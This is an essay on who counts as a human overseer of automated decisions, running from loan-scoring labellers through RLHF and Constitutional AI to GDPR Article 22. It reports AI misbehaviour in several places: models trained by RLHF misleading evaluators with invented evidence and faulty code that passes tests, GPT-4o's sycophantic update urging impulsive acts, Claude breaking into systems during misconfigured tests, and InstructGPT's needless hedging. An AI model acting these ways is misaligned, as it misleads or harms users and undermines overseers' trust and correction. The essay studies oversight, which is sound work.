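Each label is one of 50,000, or 0.002 per cent of the data. A labeller who gets 10 per cent of her 2,000 files wrong mislabels 200, or 0.4 per cent of the data. If her mistakes are random, they have little effect. Suppose 20 per cent of the borrowers in a group the model can't distinguish between were unsound. Log loss is lowest when the group's score equals the share of its files labelled unsound, so correct labels would give a score of 0.200. Her random mistakes would raise it to about 0.202.

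Mistakes that all point the same way can do much more. Suppose 500 of the files show a salary gap and 100 of those are unsound, so the right score is again 0.20. The labeller receives 20 of the 500, including 16 sound ones, and marks all 20 unsound because she thinks a salary gap always means trouble. Now 116 of the 500 files carry an unsound mark, and the score rises to 0.232. The software will automatically refuse similar applicants in future, although a loan officer should have read their files. (This assumes a model flexible enough to score the group separately.)

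Sixteen wrong marks out of 50,000 have moved a whole class of applicants across the limit of 0.22. The labeller doesn't know she did this, because she never sees a score and nobody has told her the limit.

The lender could have three people mark each file and use the majority's answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that, on a different task (comparing summaries), taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. A majority vote would probably correct for one labeller's prejudice about salary gaps, but not for a bad instruction that all 25 labellers follow correctly.

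### Active learning

In active learning, the training software chooses which files a labeller marks, and this tends to give each of her marks more influence. One common rule is to choose the files with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the model's score. Entropy is 0.69 for a score of 0.5, 0.54 for 0.23 and 0.20 for 0.05. The labeller would therefore receive a file scored 0.5 well before one scored 0.05, where her answer would probably confirm the model's prediction.

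In the lender's middle band, the software also picks out uncertain cases and sends them to a person. The loan officer's answer decides a pending application, whereas a labeller's answer has no effect on the borrower in the file, who received his loan years ago.

They would also see different cases. Active learning sends a labeller the files the model is least sure about, which score near 0.5, and the lender refuses everyone who scores that high. She might rarely see a file near 0.22, where a small change in the score determines whether anybody reads the application. The lender could send her those files instead, which might make the model more accurate where it matters most, but she would still be labelling other people's files.

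### Human feedback on language models

Whether a loan file is "unsound" has a fairly definite answer once the designers have defined the term. There is usually no such answer to whether a chatbot's reply is good, so developers of language models (programs that generate text) often ask labellers which of several replies is better. They call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

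*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, an early large language model, into InstructGPT, which was better at doing what users asked. Labellers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers shows which answer the labeller preferred in each of 36 pairs.

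The researchers used these pairs to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual way to connect scores with preferences is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a labeller chooses A is about 0.73. If the labeller chooses A, the log loss is 0.31, and the software widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the software makes a larger change in the other direction.

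Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. A labeller who thinks both answers are dangerous can therefore say which is worse, but she cannot use the comparison alone to record that neither is fit to use.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 more prompts and the reward model scores them. The training software makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model. Although the method is named after human feedback, this stage is designed to run without labellers or other people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had described a similar division of work, in which the software first learns what to achieve from a user's feedback and then learns how to achieve it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*,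 explain that developers rely on an automatic substitute because scores from real people would need "humans in the loop", which would cost too much.

### Whose judgement the labels carry

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers considered this quite high, and it was about the same as the rate among researchers on an earlier summarisation project. To save money, they had only one contractor label most of the comparisons. In roughly a quarter of cases, a different contractor would probably have chosen the other answer.

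The researchers chose the contractors partly for agreeing with them on a test, wrote their instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

Instructions to labellers may sometimes have affected the finished model in ways nobody wanted. The researchers had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, though probably no labeller wanted it to be cautious about such a question.

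The researchers also decided what labellers should prioritise when a user asked for something harmful. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who thought safety should come first in training too had no authority to change this.

Earlier projects had more trouble getting labellers to apply the researchers' standards. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired labellers only 38 per cent of the time on one task and 46 per cent on another. The labellers were choosing the best of four texts, so guessing would have given 25 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says a later team responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, regular contact and feedback, and reached about 77 per cent on its own task.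 Researchers also disagreed among themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that those on the summarisation project agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed.

Closer agreement makes labels more consistent, but it also makes them a less independent check on the people who wrote the instructions. A labeller at the invented lender may think the designers' rule about missed payments is unfair to someone who paid late but repaid everything. She still marks the file unsound if she does her job properly.

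### Labellers as overseers in alignment research

The best case for counting labellers as overseers comes from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers there often use "overseer" for whoever evaluates a model's behaviour during training and so supplies the signal it learns from. This could be a user, a team of engineers or a hired labeller. Wen and colleagues, for instance, use "scalable oversight" for research on helping human evaluators judge capable AI systems.

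There is good reason for this usage, because a labeller who ranks harmful answers last may help to prevent thousands of them, while someone who blocks a harmful answer prevents only that one. Feedback also had a large effect on InstructGPT. In a comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion adjustable values to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

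Engineers can also repeat the training by having labellers rank the newest model's answers, fitting another reward model and training again. A labeller then sees what the model is doing, and her ranking can help correct it. This puts her in much the same position as the statistics tutors whom Faas and colleagues placed on the loop. Some proposals go further and have the overseer judge each action before it is carried out, which would make her a gate, like the loan officer at 0.20.

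Most labellers have much less power than that, and know less about the system in use. Someone overseeing the finished product would need to know how people use its answers, but OpenAI's labellers could not see where anyone would use the answers they ranked. The researchers at first asked them whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

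The labellers couldn't stop the product either. A labeller who found an answer alarming could rank it last or raise it in the chat room, but training would continue unless somebody else halted it. If she resigned, another contractor could replace her. If all 40 had left at once, the company would have had no new labels, but any model already in use would have kept running.

In alignment research, the overseer is often a single idealised person who knows what she wants, judges the model's behaviour and controls its training. A company divides that role among researchers who set the standard, labellers who apply it, and engineers and managers who decide what to do with the results. The labellers are the ones who look closely at individual answers, but they have very little power to act on what they see.

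It is still reasonable to call them overseers of training, as long as nobody takes this to mean they oversee the product. The lender's labellers have a weaker claim to that title, because they mark old loan files and never see what the model does with those files.

### Errors that labellers cannot detect

Labellers also have to recognise bad answers. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this harder. They recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators saw work from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

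The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model fitted to that task and once with one fitted to general preferences about chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed two easy tests, to imitate how the students checked programs. No person rated its code during that training.

| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
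|---|---|---|
| Questions: task-specific reward model | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions: general reward model | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' work after training, although it was barely more accurate. The trained question-answering model gave invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read but could still pass every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their higher error rate.

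Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages short. In about 86 to 88 per cent of the question-answering examples, too little of the passage remained for the model to work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

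Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and the full passages, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer became less accurate as its rewards increased. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, but they found that the software had shortened many of the programming problems too. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original experiment provides little evidence of how strongly this happens in normal practice.

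The original researchers defended their set-up in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the same critique. They said such shortening is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents.

The critics have the better argument about the training. A developer who found that a model could not see the text it was answering questions about would normally fix that, and doing so removed the effect in the one case the critics tested. But their objection is about where the misleading answers came from, and people still accepted those answers. Even before RLHF, evaluators judged wrongly between 31 and 43 per cent of the time under these time limits. Labellers under similar pressure may reward many wrong answers without realising it.

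A simpler reason the lender's labellers could miss errors is that a file may omit the fact that matters. If it shows that a borrower's salary stopped but leaves out his severance payment, even a careful labeller may mark it unsound. She will never meet the applicant whose score rises as a result.

### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also replace some labellers with another model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe in *Constitutional AI* how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels identifying those answers. They write that "the only human oversight" came from a list of about ten rules or principles, which they called a constitution.

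The method begins with a model that tries to help with any request. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers' software then prompts the model to criticise its reply under one of the principles and rewrite it. The new reply explains that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers train the model on many such rewritten replies.

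Next, the model produces pairs of replies to harmful requests, and an AI model picks the better one according to a principle. These choices serve the same purpose as the labellers' comparisons for InstructGPT. The researchers fit a preference model to them and use that model to supply the reward. Contract workers later preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

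The phrase "only human oversight" applies just to judgements about harm, where people wrote the standard and left an AI model to apply it to each pair. People still labelled the data that trained the model to be helpful, and contract workers wrote many of the harmful requests.

It is also a loose use of "oversight". Writing the principles is more like setting an objective, which Coglianese and Lehr saw as a way for officials to keep control of an algorithm. A person can write a principle without looking at any particular reply. But Bai and colleagues make a good point that anyone can read ten principles and object to them, while nobody can realistically read and summarise tens of thousands of labels. Researchers can also revise a principle without paying for a new set of labels. Bai and colleagues also warn that using AI to supervise AI automates more of the decision-making and may make it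 harder to see.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduced the human contribution further by testing whether a model could learn ethical behaviour from a single written principle. It found that a general principle could partly replace a long list, though specific principles were still useful.

AI feedback had not made human labels obsolete by August 2026, when Mitchell and colleagues described human feedback as a common way to train language models. The share of labelling that people still do is harder to determine, partly because developers often keep their labels private and may combine human and AI labels in one reward model, as Bai and colleagues did.

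Some of the remaining human feedback comes from people who use the product. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could then reinforce itself. For example, a tired user might approve an AI agent's actions without reading them, and the developer might train the next model on those approvals.

Suppose the lender replaces its 25 labellers with a language model that marks the 50,000 files using a one-page definition of "unsound". The new marks may be better or worse, and some scores will change, but the software will still refuse an applicant with a score of 0.23 without anybody reading her file.

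### Workers behind Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a worker is labelling data or deciding cases. Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and sensors recorded what they took, and Amazon charged them afterwards. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the system depended on about 1,000 workers in India, and that people had reviewed roughly 700 of every 1,000 purchases in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying that the workers mainly labelled video to improve the software, and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the software could not determine what a customer had taken.

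Suppose a customer picks up two yoghurts and puts one back, and a worker watching the video records one. If Amazon's software waits for his answer before charging her, he is a human in the loop of her purchase. If the software has already charged her for two and his answer produces a refund, he is on the loop. If his answer is used only as a training example, she still pays for two, and he is in the loop of training the software but has no part in her purchase.

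He might watch the same video and press the same key in all three cases. The important differences are when his answer arrives and what Amazon does with it. Amazon could also use the same answer first to complete the receipt and then to train the model.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' Expensify example is clearer than their Alexa one. The expense-claims app seemed to read receipts automatically, but in 2017 it emerged that the company was paying people to type in handwritten ones. Those people helped produce the claim a customer was waiting for, whereas the Alexa technicians became involved only after the customer had an answer.

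Just Walk Out looks mostly like Expensify in The Information's account and mostly like Alexa in Amazon's. But even Amazon said that workers checked some purchases, so on either account some customers had a human in the loop and others did not. If the reported figure was right, people took part in about 70 per cent of purchases in 2022. If they had checked only 50 in every 1,000, the other 950 customers would have had nobody in the loop, even if workers later labelled the video of every purchase.

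## Advance limits, later correction and oversight of a running system

The programmers, designers and labellers at the invented lender finish building the scoring model before an applicant submits her form. But many of them still work there, and some can change the system while it is in use. A designer who raises the upper limit because the software has been rejecting good applicants is also correcting a system in use. Whether she is overseeing it depends on when she can intervene, what she knows about its results and whether her intervention has any effect.

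### Three times to intervene

Baum and Laux, who treat oversight as a corrective role, distinguish three times at which someone can correct a process that would otherwise run without her:

- During operation ("synchronous" in their terms), she watches the system and can change a result before it takes effect. An analyst at the lender might see each refusal on a screen and be able to stop the letter.
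- By later review ("asynchronous"), she reads last month's results and has the limits changed or the model retrained.
- By limits set beforehand ("anticipatory"), she restricts what the system may do before it does anything.

A person intervenes during operation if she acts before the result takes effect, however long that takes, and carries out a later review if she acts afterwards. Suppose the lender held its refusal letters until Friday, and an analyst went through the week's batch of about 530 before they went out. She would be intervening during operation, although some of the applications would be days old. If the software sent the letters immediately and she read the same list on Friday, she would be doing a later review.

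Only someone who intervenes while the system is running can change the result for the applicant at 0.23. Later review and advance limits change the process, so they affect the people who apply after her. But Baum and Laux think advance limits may work for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow. Wiener had a similar worry about speed.

### Separating advance limits from ordinary design

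Any design choice restricts what a system does later, so Baum and Laux set three conditions for an advance limit to count as oversight. The person setting it must be acting on a live decision process. She must intend the limit for a specific setting and not for the system's behaviour in general. Most importantly, she must be able to inspect the results and revise the limit in light of them. If nobody can revisit a choice during the system's life, Baum and Laux call it design.

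In their self-driving car example, someone who can adjust how sensitive the emergency brakes are, perhaps within a range fixed by law, is still on the loop. She can't affect an emergency under way, but she can review how the car behaved and change the setting for the next one.

Three hypothetical designers each choose 0.22 as an upper limit. Anna chose it before release and has since moved to another project. Beth works for a software company that sells one model to forty lenders, with 0.22 as the default. Carol works at the lender, checks each month what has happened to applicants near the limit, and can change the limit. Only Carol meets all three conditions, because Anna can no longer revise her choice and Beth made hers for lenders in general.

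Excluding Beth looks a little arbitrary, because she could correct a fault for forty lenders at once. But if she studies the lenders' complaints and sends out a better model, Baum and Laux can count that as later review. They use the EU AI Act's terms "provider", for the body that develops a system, and "deployer", for the body that uses it. The provider is responsible for updates over a longer period, during which the deployer sets up, runs and inspects the system. Beth can therefore be on the loop as the provider's employee without setting a limit for any particular lender.

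A weakness of the revision condition is that it requires only that a person *can* inspect and revise. Carol would still meet it if she hadn't opened a monthly report for two years. Baum and Laux could reply that she would be on the loop but not an overseer, because they also expect an overseer to be prepared and in a position to monitor. That reply is fair, but it means the three conditions identify people who could oversee a system, whether or not they do.

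### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what else an overseer needs. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, as does Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and argue that a person is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
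- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

How much power an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone watching a factory robot might need a stop button. Someone overseeing software that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the developer. The overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or if nobody in the workplace takes notice of what the overseer does.

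Self-control can fail because a person is drunk or exhausted, or because the job is so dull that a normal person can't concentrate on it. To show why intentions also matter, Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly, though he may have all the power, knowledge and self-control he needs.

On their account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for a particular thing. The programmer was not responsible for stopping the refusal at 0.23, because she knew nothing about it.

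The table applies the conditions to the risk that the invented lender's software wrongly refuses applicants. It assumes that the programmer, designer and labeller have taken on no extra duties since release.

| Person | Causal power | Knowledge | Self-control and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Can change the code when somebody asks her to | Knows the code but sees no results | Wants the code to match the specification |
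| Designer | Can move the limits if she still has the authority | Knows the results only if somebody sends them to her | May care more about bad loans than wrong refusals |
| Labeller | None over the running system | Knows old files but never sees a score | May tire over 2,000 files; wants to follow the instructions |
| Release tester | Can argue against a release; none afterwards | Knows how many mistakes the model made on test files | May feel pressed to meet a launch date |
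| Monitoring engineer | Can ask for a change | Sees approvals and repayments, but little about refusals | Wants to find faults, if the lender rewards her for it |

These people differ from a loan officer in power and knowledge, not in self-control or intentions, since a loan officer can also be tired or have the wrong priorities. The labeller has neither power nor knowledge. The programmer and the designer have some power but lack the information they would need to know when to use it.

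The monitoring engineer has the best information, but her power depends on other people. If her requests go to a manager who never reads them, she has a pseudo-option. The statistics tutors whom Faas and colleagues studied had a milder version of this problem. The lecturer sensibly held back the tutors' feedback to check its quality before students used a changed assistant. Faas and colleagues redesigned the tutors' screens, but concluded that no interface can make up for a missing link between an overseer's interventions and the system's behaviour.

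If the engineer has the knowledge and the designer has the power, it is unclear whether anyone is overseeing the system. Sterz and colleagues wrote their definition for one person, so neither woman would be effective alone, but they say the definition could be adapted to cover groups. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) are less strict in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, allowing a team to share the work and an overseer to stop a system and call in developers to adapt it.

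That is more realistic for a large organisation, as long as the message gets through faster than it did in Colorado's benefits system.

Sterz and colleagues also state that engineering decisions are not themselves part of oversight, even when an overseer makes them. Yet they count adjusting a system's parameters to improve its results as one way an overseer can exercise influence. Raising the lender's limit from 0.22 to 0.25 could therefore be either an engineering decision or an act of oversight. Baum and Laux's condition about revision helps to distinguish the two. Carol is correcting the system if she raises the limit because a review found that the software was refusing the wrong people, but she is making an ordinary commercial decision if she raises it because the lender wants more business.

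Ditz and colleagues accept that people matter at every stage of an AI system's life, but reserve "oversight" in its narrower sense for run time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly describes oversight as deliberate and says it "does not arise incidentally", which would rule out a labeller who improves a system merely by doing her job. These works share several authors, so their agreement counts for less. Kevin Baum, for instance, co-wrote the papers by Sterz and colleagues and by Ditz and colleagues, and the one with Laux. This usage of "oversight" is clear and useful, but other researchers may not share it.

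### Wrong refusals after a factory closes

Suppose a large factory near the hypothetical lender closes, and many of its workers go a month or two without pay before they find new jobs. The model learned from older files that a gap in salary is a bad sign, so it gives these people risk scores that are too high.

Before the closure, 5 per cent of the 2,300 automatic refusals each month were wrong, or 115. Afterwards the figure is 12 per cent, or 276. ("Wrong" here means that an accurate score would have been 0.22 or lower. It doesn't include the sound borrowers whom the lender knowingly turns away by setting the limit where it does. To keep the sums simple, the total number of refusals stays the same.)

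The lender's repayment figures cover only approved borrowers, so they would not show the change. The monitoring engineer could instead pick 200 refusals at random each month and ask loan officers to read the files, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. The officers would expect to find about 10 wrong refusals in a normal month and about 24 after the closure, an increase too large to be due to chance. With a sample of only 20, they would expect one before and two or three after, and might easily miss the difference.

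Reading all 2,300 files would take 1,150 hours a month and might not work well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the system's weak points or concentrating on borderline cases. The engineer could likewise choose more files with salary gaps, but she would then need to correct for that choice when estimating the error rate for all refusals.

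How much harm the closure does also depends on when she reviews the model. This table applies if the lender corrects the model as soon as she has reviewed it.

| Wrong refusals before the correction | Review after one month | Review after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 276 | 1,656 |
| Expected without the closure | 115 | 690 |
| Extra because of the closure | 161 | 966 |

If the early correction brings the rate back to 5 per cent, the software will wrongly refuse 851 people over the whole six months instead of 1,656. The engineer may have the same skill and power in both cases, and the difference is due to whoever decided how often she should review the refusals.

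Correcting the model does not by itself change anything for the 276 or 1,656 people who have already had their letters. The lender could run the corrected model on the stored forms and write to everyone who now scores 0.22 or below, but a person would have to decide to do that. By then, some of the applicants would have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or given up on whatever they needed the money for.

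An advance limit could have worked sooner. Carol might have set the software to send applications to a loan officer whenever the weekly number of refusals involving a salary gap rose by half. That would have caught this closure within a week or two, but it would miss a shock that showed up elsewhere on the form. She would also need to keep checking that the rule was sending the right files to people who had time to read them.

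### When continued retraining is enough

If delay causes most of the harm, frequent retraining might make individual human decisions unnecessary. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined when this might be true in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about how the system behaves on average over a period much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain.

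In such a situation, developers don't need to foresee every difficult case. When the world changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases eventually corrects it. The bad period is tolerable because no single mistake does much harm.

In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most harm any one decision can do compared with the best alternative, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from what has happened so far. The damage before retraining is therefore at most ρk. Suppose the lender's model makes 10,000 decisions a month, none of which can cost more than $1,000. If new data takes one month to affect the model, the cap is $10 million. If it takes six months, the cap is $60 million. The real losses would be far smaller, because they would reach the cap only if every decision were as bad as possible.

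Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a model that does what its developers want, within a fixed multiple of

ρk√T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. With four times as many decisions, the bound on the total shortfall only doubles, so the bound on the average halves.

To argue that retraining can achieve this, Christiano splits the total shortfall into one piece for each decision. Each piece is what we lose if the system makes that decision as it actually does and then behaves ideally afterwards. Training reduces these losses. A standard result gives the √T bound if the training problem is convex, roughly a single bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano offers the bound as a reasonable expectation and not a proof. He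 also acknowledges that nobody can calculate the true loss from each decision. Somebody still has to find a good objective, and he thinks that is the main difficulty.

This is probably the strongest argument for relying on people who never look at a pending case. If it holds, labellers and engineers who keep retraining the lender's model could protect applicants as a group quite well. But that would be later review, because they would be changing a live system in response to its results. The argument does not support relying on the 25 labellers who marked the original files and then stopped.

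The argument also depends on information the lender doesn't have. Christiano assumes the system sometimes acts at random, so that developers can learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The lender would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants above 0.22 and see whether they repaid. If it retrains only on people it approved, it may never discover that the factory workers were good borrowers.

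A refusal can be high-stakes for the applicant even if a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a month can easily absorb the mistake. If the applicant at 0.23 needed the loan to keep her business open, better average results next month would come too late for her. A rule that requires a human to consider her case would presumably be there for her benefit, so the lender's ability to absorb the mistake is a poor reason to drop it.

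The argument fails where a single error is irreversible, because ρ becomes so large that later improvement can't make up for it. Uber corrected most of the faults in its test cars, but only after one had killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Christiano knew this, and presented the low-stakes case as one part of the alignment problem that researchers could usefully tackle on its own, with catastrophes as the other part. He added that many small decisions can still go badly wrong together. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" without any one decision standing out.

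### Approving a release

When retraining would come too late to prevent a harm, somebody has to act beforehand. The people who built the system usually have their last chance to do this when they decide whether to release it.

Releasing a model is a separate decision process, and the manager who must approve the release is in the loop. At the hypothetical lender, the manager receives a finished model with its test results and either approves its release or orders more work. A tester is also in this loop if the lender's rules forbid a release without her report. She is on the loop if the release goes ahead unless she objects.

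The manager may meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for this decision. She can reject the model, she has the test results, she has time to think, and she wants the model to be sound. If the tests had shown that 12 per cent of refusals were wrong, she could have sent it back. But the factory was still open when she approved the model, so no test on the lender's existing files would have shown that figure. She approves perhaps one model a year, and it then processes about 120,000 applications without her.

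Mitchell and colleagues think this problem is worse for AI agents. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, and testing long sequences of actions takes far more resources than testing single answers. Agents can also do things that are hard or impossible to undo. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to supervise agents while they run, and complain that developers leave most of this work to users.

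The manager could still prepare for risks she can't foresee by approving the model on condition that somebody checks 200 refusals every month and can suspend the automatic refusals if too many are wrong. She would then have arranged for oversight, but the person checking the refusals would provide it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI's developers approved an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The release turned out to be a mistake, and they corrected the running system within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

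OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, had probably combined to cause this. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had experts talk to each new model, in what staff called "vibe checks". None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and released the model.

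The correction was much quicker than the lender's monthly review:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Watched early use and users' feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
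| Monday 28 | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) supports the end of this timeline. It reported on 29 April that OpenAI had restored the old version for free users overnight and expected to finish restoring it for paying users later that day. Only OpenAI has described what the testers noticed, though it had little to gain by admitting that it had overruled them.

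The testers were in much the same position as the lender's monitoring engineer. They had noticed something important, but not clearly enough to name it, and other people decided what to do about it. After the release, OpenAI's staff had the information and the power to act. The new system prompt meets Baum and Laux's conditions for an advance limit, since staff wrote it for a live product after seeing how it behaved, and could change the prompt again. Withdrawing the model was a correction after review.

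So developers can oversee a running system, and here they did it fairly well. Their oversight consisted of watching ChatGPT after 24 April and changing it. Someone who helped train the update and then went on holiday would have done as much of the earlier work as her colleagues but taken no part in the oversight.

Even this quick correction came after many people had used the faulty version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week but didn't say how many had received the update. Restoring the old model did nothing about advice that people had already taken. If someone asked whether to leave her job and the chatbot encouraged her to, no OpenAI employee had considered that reply before she read it.

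Developers can also take much longer to notice a problem. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured tests had let its models break into three organisations' systems. The cases went back to April, but Anthropic found them only after starting a review on 23 July.

OpenAI responded to the sycophancy episode partly by changing how it approves releases. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when the measurements looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its expert testers' opinions. If the company keeps these promises, a tester who thinks a model feels slightly off will have a better chance of stopping its launch, at least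 if she can persuade whoever makes the final decision.

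## Which people the law on automated decisions counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". This comes close to requiring a human in the loop, though the article doesn't use that phrase. Counting programmers and labellers as human involvement would leave the rule without effect and conflict with other parts of the law.

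### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The GDPR's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, give "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example.

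That example is good evidence that the law doesn't count the people who build a system as human involvement in its decisions. People design and program every online credit form, so if their work made a refusal partly human, the rule could never cover the drafters' own example.

European data protection regulators published guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. They wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A loan officer can meet that test. The labeller has no authority over any applicant's result. The programmer may have authority to change the code, but she has never seen the data on the applicant who scored 0.23.

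The regulators also read Article 22 as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. On their reading, the lender needs a justification to refuse the applicant by software, even if she never objects. Article 22 allows three: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

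The right to obtain human intervention is hard to reconcile with counting programmers as humans in the loop. Anyone who uses this right has already received a decision that programmers, designers and labellers helped to shape, so she must be entitled to more than their work.

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to move away from reading Article 22 as a prohibition by proposing new wording that would set out when companies may take solely automated decisions. The proposal kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so it would give programmers no better claim to count as a human in the loop than they have now. Rijo still described the existing text as the law in October 2026.

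### Token reviews and Uber's drivers

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation" and warned in 2019 that rules on purely automated decisions do not apply to it. Regulators interpret the rules as covering it, because a reviewer who approves every score does not count as human involvement. The main difficulty is proof, since an outsider cannot easily tell a careful reviewer from a careless one who reaches the same results.

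Police in Durham, England, introduced software in 2017 that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, discusses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were operating by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This advice fits the regulators' guidelines well, though the EDPS does not present it as an interpretation of the law.

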